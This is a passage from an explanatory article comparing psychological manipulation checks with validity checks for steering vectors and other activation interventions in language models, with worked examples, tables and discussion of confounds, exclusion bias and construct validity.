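# Manipulation checks for representation interventions in language models

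## What is a manipulation check, and what would it check in a language model?

A manipulation check is a measurement that shows whether a treatment changed what the experimenter wanted it to change. Psychologists use these checks mostly when a treatment is meant to change an inner state, such as anxiety or gratitude, that nobody can set directly. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have recently begun to run similar experiments. They alter numbers inside the model while it runs to raise or lower a concept such as honesty, then record how the model's behaviour changes. This kind of alteration is called a representation intervention. As in psychology, researchers need to know whether the treatment changed honesty or something else that affects the same behaviour.

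### An experiment on gratitude

In *Gratitude*, DeSteno, Li and colleagues (2014) tested whether feeling grateful makes people more patient with money. They randomly assigned 75 people to write for five minutes about an event that had made them grateful, an event that had made them happy, or a typical day. The participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well words such as "grateful" and "happy" described their current feelings. Finally, they made 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum one week to six months later.

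The writing task is the manipulation, and the ratings are the manipulation check. The money choices are the outcome, meaning the behaviour the researchers want to explain by a change in gratitude. Gratitude is what psychologists call the construct. The corresponding term in an experiment on a language model is the target concept, meaning the property the researcher says the intervention changes.

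On average, people in the grateful group wanted $63 immediately to give up $85 in three months, while people in the other two groups would accept $55. The study included the happy group to test the alternative explanation that any pleasant feeling makes people patient. That comparison only works if the two writing tasks produced different feelings, and the ratings suggest that they did. The grateful group reported more gratitude than the happy group after controlling for happiness, and the happy group reported more happiness after controlling for gratitude. But the separation was incomplete, as the two ratings correlated at 0.57. The grateful group was also significantly more patient than the other two groups combined, but its difference from the happy group alone fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = .08).

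Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, explain why the ratings are there at all. An experimenter cannot directly produce the changes in the brain that correspond to a feeling, and so has to guess at a situation that will produce it in most people. The guess can fail outright, as when viewers find a terrifying film silly. It can also succeed and do something extra, as when a sad film makes viewers sad and also hostile toward the person who showed it. A check can therefore cover states that the experimenter did not want as well as the one he or she did. (Psychologists disagree about whether checks inside an experiment do more good than harm.)

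Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025) report a failed check in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*. They gave 132 adults a similar writing task online to see how gratitude and anger affect people's use of advice. Gratitude ratings did not rise in the group that wrote about gratitude, nor did anger ratings in the group that wrote about anger, so the researchers could not test their hypotheses about the two emotions. Without the ratings, they might have taken a lack of difference in advice-taking as evidence that gratitude doesn't affect it. One weakness of the check was that the second set of ratings came after the advice task, when a brief feeling could already have faded.

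### What there is to change inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations.

Each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's original vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Later layers take their input from it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer removes it, so an experimenter can add something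 at a middle layer and still affect the model's output.

A single entry in the residual stream has no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are particular combinations of entries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which earlier work found such directions.

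### How researchers build and apply a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to the activations to raise or lower a concept. An early method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two prompts, for example one for love and one for hate. The researcher runs the model on both and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Two prompts always differ in more than one respect, however, and the difference includes all of it. The method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over many pairs instead, so that accidental differences tend to cancel. The paired examples, with and without the concept, form the contrast set, and the steering vector is their mean difference:

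v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, and h(xᵢ⁺) and h(xᵢ⁻) are the activations for the i-th example with and without the concept, at one chosen layer and token position. To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation h during a new run with

h′ = h + c·v

where c is the steering strength. It plays the part of a dose, and a negative c lowers the concept.

Suppose a model had activations with only two entries, and a contrast set for gratitude held two pairs.

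| | With gratitude | Without gratitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Mean | | | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 1). If a new prompt gives the activation h = (1, 3), a strength of 0.5 changes it to (1, 3) + 0.5 · (2, 1) = (2, 3.5), and a strength of −0.5 changes it to (0, 2.5). The vector added at strength 0.5 has a length of about 1.12, which is roughly 35% of the activation's length of 3.16.

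That percentage is often more informative than c, because researchers scale c differently. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the raw mean difference by 0.8 in its main tests, while *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) states strengths relative to the average size of the residual stream. A strength of 0.5 may therefore be a much bigger push in one paper than in another. Strong pushes can make the text worse. Braun notes that even a vector that works on average may do nothing on some inputs, or move the model in the wrong direction.

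Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran an experiment similar in design to the gratitude experiment. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. Each vector therefore contrasts one emotion with the others rather than with matched neutral text. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and added a vector at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Adding the vector is the manipulation and the rating is the outcome. For evidence about whether each vector represented its emotion, they examined which unrelated documents gave high values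 along it, and found text expressing the matching emotion. They concede that the vectors probably still contain some accidental features of the stories.

Steering vectors are one of several kinds of representation intervention. Another is ablation, in which the experimenter sets part of the activations to zero or to an average value, or subtracts their component along one direction. In the example above, removing the direction (2, 1) from (1, 3) leaves (−1, 2). DeepMind (2018) ablated single neurons and found that those with an easily recognisable role were no more important to the network than the rest.

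In activation patching, the experimenter records a model's activations on one input and copies some of them into the same layer during a run on another input. If the second output now resembles the first, the copied activations carried information that matters for the difference between the two outputs.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from many thousands. Researchers name a feature based on the texts on which it is strongly active, and can then turn it up or down much like a steering vector. The name is an interpretation, so it needs checking as much as a steering vector's name does.

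### Two inferences

If an experimenter adds a gratitude vector to a model and the model then makes more patient choices, concluding that gratitude makes the model patient requires two separate inferences: that the vector increased the model's gratitude, and that this increase caused the more patient choices.

The two-number example shows how the second can fail when the first is sound. Suppose the first entry tracks gratitude, the second tracks general cheerfulness, and patience depends on cheerfulness alone. Steering at 0.5 raises gratitude from 1 to 2, so a check on gratitude succeeds. It also raises cheerfulness from 3 to 3.5, so patience goes up. Both measurements match the researcher's predictions, but the increase in gratitude did not cause the increase in patience.

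The first inference can fail even when behaviour changes as expected. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that in psychological experiments that use prompts, a manipulation may alter a model's output without engaging the mechanism the researcher has in mind. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Everyone agrees that...", which may bring out the language of conformity without anything that corresponds to social pressure. Working on activations instead of prompts does not remove the problem, because the contrast set is still text.

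A successful measurement of the concept does not settle the second inference either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an activation may contain decodable information that the model does not use. The second inference therefore also needs evidence that connects the change in the concept with the change in behaviour. In the gratitude study, part of that evidence was that people's gratitude ratings predicted their patience, while their happiness ratings did not.

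### What else could explain the change

If behaviour moves after an intervention, at least four explanations compete with the one the researcher prefers:

- The vector raised a related concept that accompanies the target concept in the contrast set.
- The vector made certain output words or answer letters more probable, whatever they meant in the question.
- The push disrupted the model's processing in general, and another push of the same size might have had the same effect.
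- The model's output reflects a reaction to the test, which psychologists call a demand effect in human subjects.

The vector can pick up a related concept from the way researchers build it. A mean difference includes everything that reliably separates the two halves of the contrast set, and Bhattarai and Alhanai warn in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) that factors that occur together with the concept can contaminate the vector. If the grateful examples are also warmer and more polite than the neutral ones, averaging over more of them will not remove warmth and politeness from the vector.

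The clearest evidence for a bias toward output words comes from Gao and colleagues. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". Then they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that shifts the model's judgement toward "expected" should shift its answers toward whichever letter now stands for that word. Across four models, the vectors instead had a larger effect on the old letters under all five reassignments. The effect on the old letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 on the researchers' scale, and the effect on the meanings from −0.97 to 2.18. With the original lettering, the two effects are both 4.63, so an ordinary evaluation could not have told them apart. On a set of questions about whether actions are good or bad, however, the effect followed the meaning, and for one of the four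 models the effect on meaning was also larger in some of the other tests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a steering vector with a direct increase in the probability of the answer labels. If the two perform alike, there is little reason to think the vector changed the model's reasoning.

An intervention can change the intended concept and also disrupt the model generally. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the conditions agreed that steering had moved the emotional tone of the text as intended. Steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. If the model also made worse decisions when steered toward anger, anger would be a poor explanation, because the general disruption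 could have caused them.

To limit reactions to the test, an experimenter can often keep human participants unaware of which condition they are in. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* notes that this is harder with language models because they infer a whole context from small cues.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A language model is in several respects an easier subject than a person. DeSteno and colleagues had to compare groups of different people, because they could not have the same person write about gratitude, forget doing so, and then write about a typical day. An experimenter can run a model on the same input with and without the vector and compare the results item by item, as Gao and colleagues did. Removing the vector restores the original model, because steering does not change its parameters. However, models usually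 choose their words partly at random, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that changes as slight as word order or a comma can alter their answers, so a result on one wording may not carry over to another.

The experimenter can also read the activations directly. Hauser and colleagues argue that asking people about their feelings may change what they do next, but recording a model's activations adds nothing to its input.

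But the reading is a list of numbers, and researchers have not agreed which numbers, if any, amount to gratitude. According to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), developers design a model's training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers have not even settled whether these models work partly through representations of the sort found in biological cognition, or entirely through memorisation and a kind of table look-up. Yetman (2025) argues for the former in *Representation in large language models*.

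Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional" emotions, which are patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion and do not imply that the model feels anything. Their vectors track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, whoever it belongs to, and they found no sign in the model's activity that the assistant has a lasting emotional state. In the human study, by contrast, gratitude was a feeling that a person had while writing and, the researchers assume, still had while choosing. A researcher who reports that steering made a model "grateful" might mean any of three things, each of which would need a different check: that the model is likelier to write about gratitude, that it represents some character as grateful, or that something in it functions as gratitude does in a person.

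## What have psychologists learned about checking their manipulations?

The social psychologist Leon Festinger warned in 1953 that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will work and will match the concept the experimenter has in mind (quoted by Hauser and colleagues). Psychologists have since found that many published experiments include no check, that most checks are weak, and that a check can change how participants behave. They still disagree about how much a passed check proves.

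### How often psychologists check, and how well

In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, David Chester and Emily Lasko coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal. They found that experimenters had created the vast majority for the study at hand, without validating them first. About a third came with a check, according to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, a later paper that summarises their results. Most of the checks were a single question on which participants rated their own state, and only a few had proper evidence that the question measured that state.

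*An untested foundation?*, published by Chester's university in VCU News, reports that the articles offered no evidence of validity for about 42% of the manipulations. Readers could rely only on face validity, meaning that the procedure looked as if it should work. Chester points out that the missing evidence leaves the validity of these manipulations unknown and does not show that they failed.

Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 articles from five journals and found at least one manipulation check in 33% of them. The share ranged from 15% in *Psychological Science* to 63% in the attitudes and social cognition section of the journal that Chester and Lasko studied. Of the 204 articles with a check, 180 used a verbal check and never varied when it appeared in the procedure, so their data could not show whether its position affected the results.

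Fiedler et al. (2021) took the section with the highest share and sorted all 175 studies it published in 2018 by the quality of their checks. The percentages below are averages over several raters, so they do not add up exactly.

| What the study did | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Measured the target concept and tried to rule out other changes | 5% |
| Measured the target concept only | 19% |
| Used a check that gave away the hypothesis or the desired answer | 10% |
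| Tested only attention or memory of the instructions | 5% |
| Did not mention a check | 38% |
| Had no manipulation to check | 15% |
| Had no check for another reason, such as relying on an earlier test | 7% |

Attention and memory tests are a poor substitute for a check on the concept. A participant can remember that a film was about a shipwreck without having felt any fear. Similarly, in steering, confirming that the code added the vector at the right layer shows that the model received the treatment, but not which concept changed.

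Published checks also rarely fail. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled experiments that pushed people toward quick or careful thinking before they judged moral dilemmas. Of the 58 effect sizes from studies with a check, 56 came from studies whose check succeeded. One possible reason is that researchers are less likely to publish a study whose check failed. The pooled effect in studies with successful checks did not differ significantly from the effect in the other studies.

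### Does a passed check support the researcher's explanation?

Only some experiments need a manipulation check. In *Manipulation in Organizational Research*, Schabram, Myers and Hardin (2024) distinguish treatments, which researchers study for their own sake, from primes, which they use only to change a state they want to study. A developer who wants to know whether adding a certain vector reduces false answers is testing a treatment, and can count the false answers. But a researcher who concludes that *honesty* reduced them is using the same vector as a prime, and has to show that honesty changed.

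Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, doubt that a check can do this. They revive a 1998 argument by Harold Sigall and Judson Mills, which depends on whether the result has a plausible rival explanation. If it has none, passing the check adds nothing, and failing it may only mean that the measure was insensitive. If it has one, passing the check does not rule it out, because the manipulation may have changed both the intended variable and the rival one.

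Their example is an experiment on whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Students read a message from a speaker who says she is either fully or only slightly committed to student activities. Suppose the students rate the fully committed speaker as more likeable and also agree with her more. The manipulation check has passed, but her commitment may also have raised her status in their eyes or put them in a better mood, and either could have persuaded them.

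Sigall and Mills considered a manipulation check useful only when the outcome does not change. Passing the check then suggests that the manipulation worked and the hypothesis is wrong. Fayant and colleagues are sceptical even then, because the check may have measured something that merely accompanies the concept.

Fayant and colleagues also asked 101 researchers at a 2016 conference to review an abstract of the persuasion study. For half of them, the abstract mentioned a successful check. Of those who read about no check, 71% said that adding one would justify the conclusion that likeability caused the persuasion, but only 40% of those who read about a check said that it did justify the conclusion. Researchers apparently find a check more convincing when it is a proposed addition than when the study already has one. Fayant and colleagues worry that checks make researchers overconfident, but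 their survey is weak evidence for that. Average confidence in the finding was 5.12 out of 10 with a check and 4.53 without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Fiedler et al. defend checks on logical grounds. A hypothesis of the form "a change in x causes a change in y" predicts a change in y only if x has changed. The check tests that premise, and an experiment without one leaves it to faith. They add that the check has to be operationally independent of the outcome, so that the same measurement does not serve as evidence for both. They also restate the problem in terms of odds:

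posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | explanation A) / P(result | explanation B)

The last term, the likelihood ratio, measures how far a result should shift belief from one explanation to another. A ratio of 1 means the result should not shift belief.

This formula helps settle much of the dispute. Suppose a researcher adds a gratitude vector to a model, the model makes more patient choices, and there are three possible explanations. The researcher has two imperfect checks, one for gratitude and one for cheerfulness. The probabilities in this example are invented.

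| Explanation | Chance that the gratitude check shows a rise | Chance that the cheerfulness check shows no rise |
|---|---|---|
| Only gratitude rose, and it caused the patience | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Only cheerfulness rose, and it caused the patience | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both rose, and cheerfulness caused the patience | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A rise on the gratitude check triples the odds of the gratitude explanation against "only cheerfulness rose", since 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Against "both rose", the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the check doesn't help to choose between them. Fayant and colleagues are therefore right about the most important rival explanation, in which the target concept did change but something else caused the effect. They go too far in treating a failed check as uninformative. A failed gratitude check has a probability of 0.1 under the gratitude explanation and 0.7 under "only cheerfulness rose", so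 it cuts the odds to a seventh of what they were. How much a failed check counts depends on how often the measure misses a real change, which is one reason to estimate that rate beforehand.

Unlike the gratitude check, the cheerfulness check can raise the odds of the gratitude explanation against both rivals. Those odds go up eightfold if the check shows no rise in cheerfulness. Fiedler et al. call this kind of check diagnostic and found it in only 5% of studies. If cheerfulness did rise, the researcher still does not know which of the two states caused the patience.

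Gruijters argues in *Making inferential leaps* (2022) that passing a manipulation check does not improve the inference to a causal explanation. In his view, checks are uninformative at best and may lead researchers to test their hypotheses less severely. He recommends that researchers instead assess how specific the manipulation is, ask how risky the theory's predictions are, try to cast doubt on alternatives, and compare the merits of competing explanations. But one obvious way to assess specificity is to measure the states that the manipulation should not have changed, which is itself a more demanding manipulation check.

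Psychologists still disagree about how many alternative explanations a researcher can realistically test. Fayant et al. object that nobody can think of every plausible alternative, let alone measure them all. Fiedler et al. agree, but argue that researchers should still rule out the alternatives that existing theory makes relevant. That seems the better policy, as long as researchers report which alternatives they tested.

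Some psychologists test statistically whether participants' scores on a manipulation check account for the change in the outcome. In simulations, Han and Lee (2024, *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*) found that the estimates became unstable when the manipulation was strong and the check accurate, which is what experimenters want. The check scores then nearly duplicate the record of who received which treatment, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

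### Why most manipulations change several things

Philosophers of causation often define an ideal intervention as one that changes a single variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. They call an intervention "fat-handed" if it also changes other causes of the outcome. The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that psychological interventions are typically fat-handed, and that psychologists have trouble telling exactly what an intervention changed because they can measure mental states only indirectly.

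We should expect this because the situations that experimenters use to produce a feeling have many other effects. Fiedler et al. give the example of research on choice overload, in which having too many options makes choosing harder. The effect differs when people choose for someone else. Telling people to do so may increase psychological distance, make them think more about gains than about avoiding losses, or change what they stand to receive. All three could matter, and the instruction changes them together.

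In another of their examples, the label may be too narrow. Some experiments found that reminders of death made people's political views more conservative, and the researchers attributed this to thoughts of mortality. But reminding students that they have not yet finished their degree, or just interrupting them during a task, may produce a similar shift. Thoughts of death might then matter only as one example of a broader sense of incompleteness. A check on thoughts of death would pass without revealing this. Similarly, a vector that a researcher names "fear of shutdown" might work only because it represents negative emotion in general. Researchers can test for this by checking whether a vector for some unrelated fear has the same effect.

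A manipulation that also changes a neighbouring concept is not always flawed. If gratitude makes people cheerful and cheerfulness makes them patient, then gratitude causes patience through cheerfulness. It is a problem when the manipulation raises cheerfulness in some way other than through gratitude. Both can happen in a language model. The steering vector may itself contain a cheerfulness component, or later layers may compute cheerfulness from the added gratitude. Measuring cheerfulness both at the layer where the vector is added and at later layers can help distinguish these cases.

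Survey researchers face a version of the problem that is even closer to work with language models, because their manipulations are text. In a typical study, respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or a dictatorship, and then say whether they would support attacking it. Respondents who read "democracy" may also imagine a richer country, or one on friendlier terms with their own. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) say such a study needs information equivalence, which means that the manipulation must not change respondents' beliefs about any background feature that could affect their answer. Researchers can test this by asking respondents about features the text never mentioned, such as the country's wealth or location.

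Language models also fill in what a text leaves out. Stories about grateful people tend to include a benefactor, a favour and often some trouble that has just ended. A vector built from these stories may change the situation the model represents, as well as any emotion in it. If the model treats the user as someone whose money problems are over, choosing the larger, later payment is sensible advice and need not reflect gratitude. To check for this, experimenters can borrow a method from survey researchers and ask the steered model about facts that gratitude should not affect, such as how much money the person in the prompt is likely to have.

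### When the check changes the outcome

Hauser and colleagues object mainly to checks that come between the treatment and the outcome. Answering a set of rating scales is part of what participants experience in the study, so scales intended only as a measurement may affect what participants do next.

Psychologists have found that checking a manipulation can change its effect. In one experiment, making people feel sorrow lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but the effect disappeared if the experimenter first asked them to describe their feelings. The question apparently led them to connect the sorrow with its actual source, so it no longer affected their view of everything else. In another set of experiments, people's judgements depended on how easily examples came to mind, as researchers had believed, but only when participants had first rated how easy the recall was. Having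 to rate their anger also changed people's cardiovascular response to a provocation.

A dispute about a well-known experiment shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether a check changed the result. In the original study, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, found cartoons funnier. A large replication found no effect, but it had added a video camera to verify that participants held the pen correctly. Another team then ran the study with and without a camera and found the effect only without it. But the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so psychologists still cannot say whether the camera explains the failed replication.

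Moving the check to the end keeps it from influencing the outcome but makes it less reliable. By then the feeling may have faded, or participants may infer it from their own behaviour. For example, participants who have just punished an opponent may conclude that they must have been angry.

The direct test is to run the experiment with and without the check. Hauser and colleagues recommend a four-group design, which we can illustrate with invented patience scores.

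| | Treatment | No treatment | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With check | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Without check | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The check has no effect on untreated participants, but the treatment has an effect of 2.0 with the check and only 0.2 without it. The extra 1.8 comes from combining the treatment with the check. A researcher who had run only the top row would have attributed the whole effect of 2.0 to gratitude. Hauser and colleagues describe this design as extremely rare. It doubles the number of participants, which is expensive with people but requires only some additional runs with a language model.

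Fiedler et al. agree that a blatant check can ruin an experiment, but argue that researchers should invent subtler ones. In one study, their group wanted participants to focus either on achieving gains or on avoiding losses. They checked this by counting which kinds of words participants found in a word puzzle. Both teams also accept checking the manipulation on a separate group of people.

### What goes wrong when researchers drop failed cases

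In 2020, Ejelöv and Luke surveyed manipulation checks in social psychology and found that researchers rarely used them in their analysis except to exclude data. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* excluded 68% of its sample for failing the checks. The researchers suspect that the questions may have confused people whom the manipulation had influenced, and they regret not running a small pilot of the final materials.

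Excluding people because a manipulation check suggests they didn't get the treatment can make the treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment influences who fails the check, the people who remain are no longer comparable.

Suppose 100 people write about gratitude and 100 write about a typical day, and the writing has no effect on patience. In each group, 50 people are habitually grateful and score 8 for patience, while the other 50 score 4. The researcher keeps only the people in the gratitude group who report high gratitude and the people in the other group who report low gratitude.

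| | Gratitude group | Typical-day group |
|---|---|---|
| Habitually grateful (patience 8) | 50 pass | 30 pass, 20 fail |
| Others (patience 4) | 30 pass, 20 fail | 50 pass |
| Mean patience, everyone | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean patience, after exclusions | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The exclusions create a one-point difference even though exactly 20% of each group failed. Equal failure rates don't prevent this bias, because different kinds of people can fail in each group. The standard remedy is to keep everyone and compare the groups as randomly assigned. Researchers can also safely exclude people who fail an attention test *before* the treatment, since the treatment can't have affected who failed, but the result then applies only to attentive people.

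Researchers who steer language models can make the same mistake when they discard outputs that are incoherent or that their scoring program cannot read. Strong steering can make such outputs more common, and they may not be a random sample. Say a model answers 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. A steering vector then turns its answers to 30 of the hard questions into gibberish, but doesn't change its accuracy on the remaining easy or hard questions. If the researcher drops those 30 and scores the rest, the model gets 54 easy and 4 hard questions right out of 70, or 83%, so the vector seems to have made it more accurate.

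Comparing the steered and unsteered runs question by question reveals the error. On the 70 questions with readable steered answers, the unsteered model also scores 83%, so the apparent improvement disappears. However, the vector may have had the least influence on the answers that stayed readable, so this comparison may understate a real effect. A more cautious approach is to report how many outputs were unreadable and calculate the score under both extremes. The steered model scores 58% if all 30 unreadable answers count as wrong and 88% if they all count as right. Since the unsteered score of 70% lies between the two, the experiment has not shown that accuracy rose or fell.

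### How the lessons apply to steering

The first practice worth copying is to check the manipulation in a separate pilot. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, a 2026 study of health communication, moved its checks into five pilot tests after participants in early trials grew tired of the long questionnaire. Hauser and colleagues advise running the pilot shortly before the main study and on similar people, because the same materials can mean something different to another group or a later generation.

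For a steering experiment, "people like those in the main study" means the same version of the model, with the vector at the same layer and strength, on prompts that resemble those in the main test. A vector that raises gratitude in short stories may do little in a multiple-choice question about money. The pilot is also the place to choose the layer and strength. A researcher who instead tries settings on the main test until behaviour changes will probably find one that works, but will have selected it for its effect on the outcome rather than on gratitude.

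The pilot should measure neighbouring concepts as well as the target, especially those that would also change the outcome. If the target is gratitude and the outcome is patience, these might include cheerfulness, politeness, a tendency to agree with the user, and beliefs about the user's finances. Fayant and colleagues also recommend manipulating the same concept in several different ways, which helps even if the researcher hasn't thought of every rival. A researcher could build one gratitude vector from stories, another from thank-you letters and a third from first-person statements by a different writer. Each vector will carry some accidental features, but probably not the same ones. If all three raise gratitude by similar amounts and only the one from letters makes the model more patient, the cause is more likely to be something about letters than gratitude itself.

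Finally, the check must not disturb the outcome. If the experimenter asks the model how it feels, the question and answer stay in its context and can influence every word it writes afterwards. The experimenter can avoid this by copying the run just before the decision, questioning only the copy, and letting the original continue. This isn't possible with a person, who has to be asked either before or after the outcome is measured.

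## How can researchers show that a direction stands for the concept it is named after?

Suppose a gratitude vector makes a model write more thankful text in a pilot. A politeness vector might do the same, so this result alone doesn't show that the vector stands for gratitude. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires, because they can't check a gratitude score against a person's true level of gratitude. So they collect evidence of construct validity, which is evidence that a measure or manipulation corresponds to the concept it is named after. Much of this evidence comes from testing predictions about what the measure should and shouldn't be related to.

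### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail.

More results can help decide whether the scores in the example measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values. All of these results fit anxiety. If the scores measured academic ambition, they should have correlated with some of the last three.

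Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of expected relations a nomological network. These relations link the concept to other concepts and to things researchers can observe, and they give the concept its meaning. Researchers have to state the network openly because people often use one word for different things. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same data may convince one and not the other.

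For a direction in a language model, the simplest measurement is a reading, which is how far an activation extends along the direction:

reading = (h · v) / |v|

With the earlier example's vector v = (2, 1) and activation h = (1, 3), the reading is (2 + 3) / 2.24 ≈ 2.24. A researcher could predict that readings along a gratitude vector will:

- be higher for a story about an unearned favour than for one about buying the same thing;
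- increase with the cost of the favour to the person who does it;
- be low if the person who receives the favour resents it;
- not depend on the length of the text, its language or its politeness.

The evidence can also show how large a problem is. Cronbach and Meehl consider a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation works for gratitude readings that correlate with text length.

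Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Following it should be easier with language models because researchers can give one model many more tests than they could give one person, as Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach to a stricter one, which counts a measure as valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. He thinks that is too hard to establish for complex capabilities in language models.

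### Two concepts, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits.

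The table below applies their design to steering vectors, using invented numbers. For both gratitude and cheerfulness, a researcher has built one vector from stories and another from multiple-choice questions. The entries are cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways.

| | Gratitude, stories | Cheerfulness, stories | Gratitude, questions | Cheerfulness, questions |
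|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude, stories | (0.97) | | | |
| Cheerfulness, stories | 0.71 | (0.96) | | |
| Gratitude, questions | **0.42** | 0.30 | (0.95) | |
| Cheerfulness, questions | 0.28 | **0.45** | 0.66 | (0.97) |

The values in parentheses measure the similarity between two vectors built from separate halves of the same contrast set. They show that each vector is reliable, meaning that a new sample of similar examples would give nearly the same vector. The bold values measure the similarity between vectors built for the same concept by different methods. They are well above zero, which is convergent evidence. They are also higher than 0.30 and 0.28, the values for pairs that share neither concept nor method, so the vectors contain something specific to each concept.

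But Campbell and Fiske also want the bold values to be higher than those for different concepts measured by the same method, and here those are 0.71 and 0.66. The gratitude vector from stories has more in common with the cheerfulness vector from stories than with the other gratitude vector. Adding one unit of it also moves the activation 0.71 units along the story vector for cheerfulness. A researcher who had built only the two gratitude vectors would have seen a respectable 0.42 and missed this. (Campbell and Fiske also compare the pattern of relations among concepts across methods, which takes at least three concepts.)

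Psychologists used the same test to reject a measure of social intelligence. Its three subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different methods. The measure therefore didn't capture a separate ability.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar problem in language models. They studied function vectors for relations such as "opposite of". Researchers make a function vector by adding up the outputs of the few model components with the largest effect on a task. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one of the models, vectors from the same prompt type had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven relations.

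The format of the prompts used to make a vector also affected steering. When the model had to continue after the word "salty", the "opposite of" vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Opiełka and colleagues then chose components for their consistency across formats, and the resulting vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format. However, the original vectors usually had larger effects when the test used the same format as the prompts they came from. A researcher who picks whichever vector works best on one test may therefore be selecting for that test's format.

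A reliable vector can still represent the concept poorly. Braun found that a vector built from about 150 pairs usually has a similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500. But in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same behaviours and found similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between the resulting vectors.

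### What else gets into a contrast set

Vectors for one concept can differ this much because each picks up the accidental features of its own contrast set. If each feature of a text adds its own fixed shift to the activation, the steering vector is roughly

v ≈ c + Σ (pₖ⁺ − pₖ⁻) · uₖ

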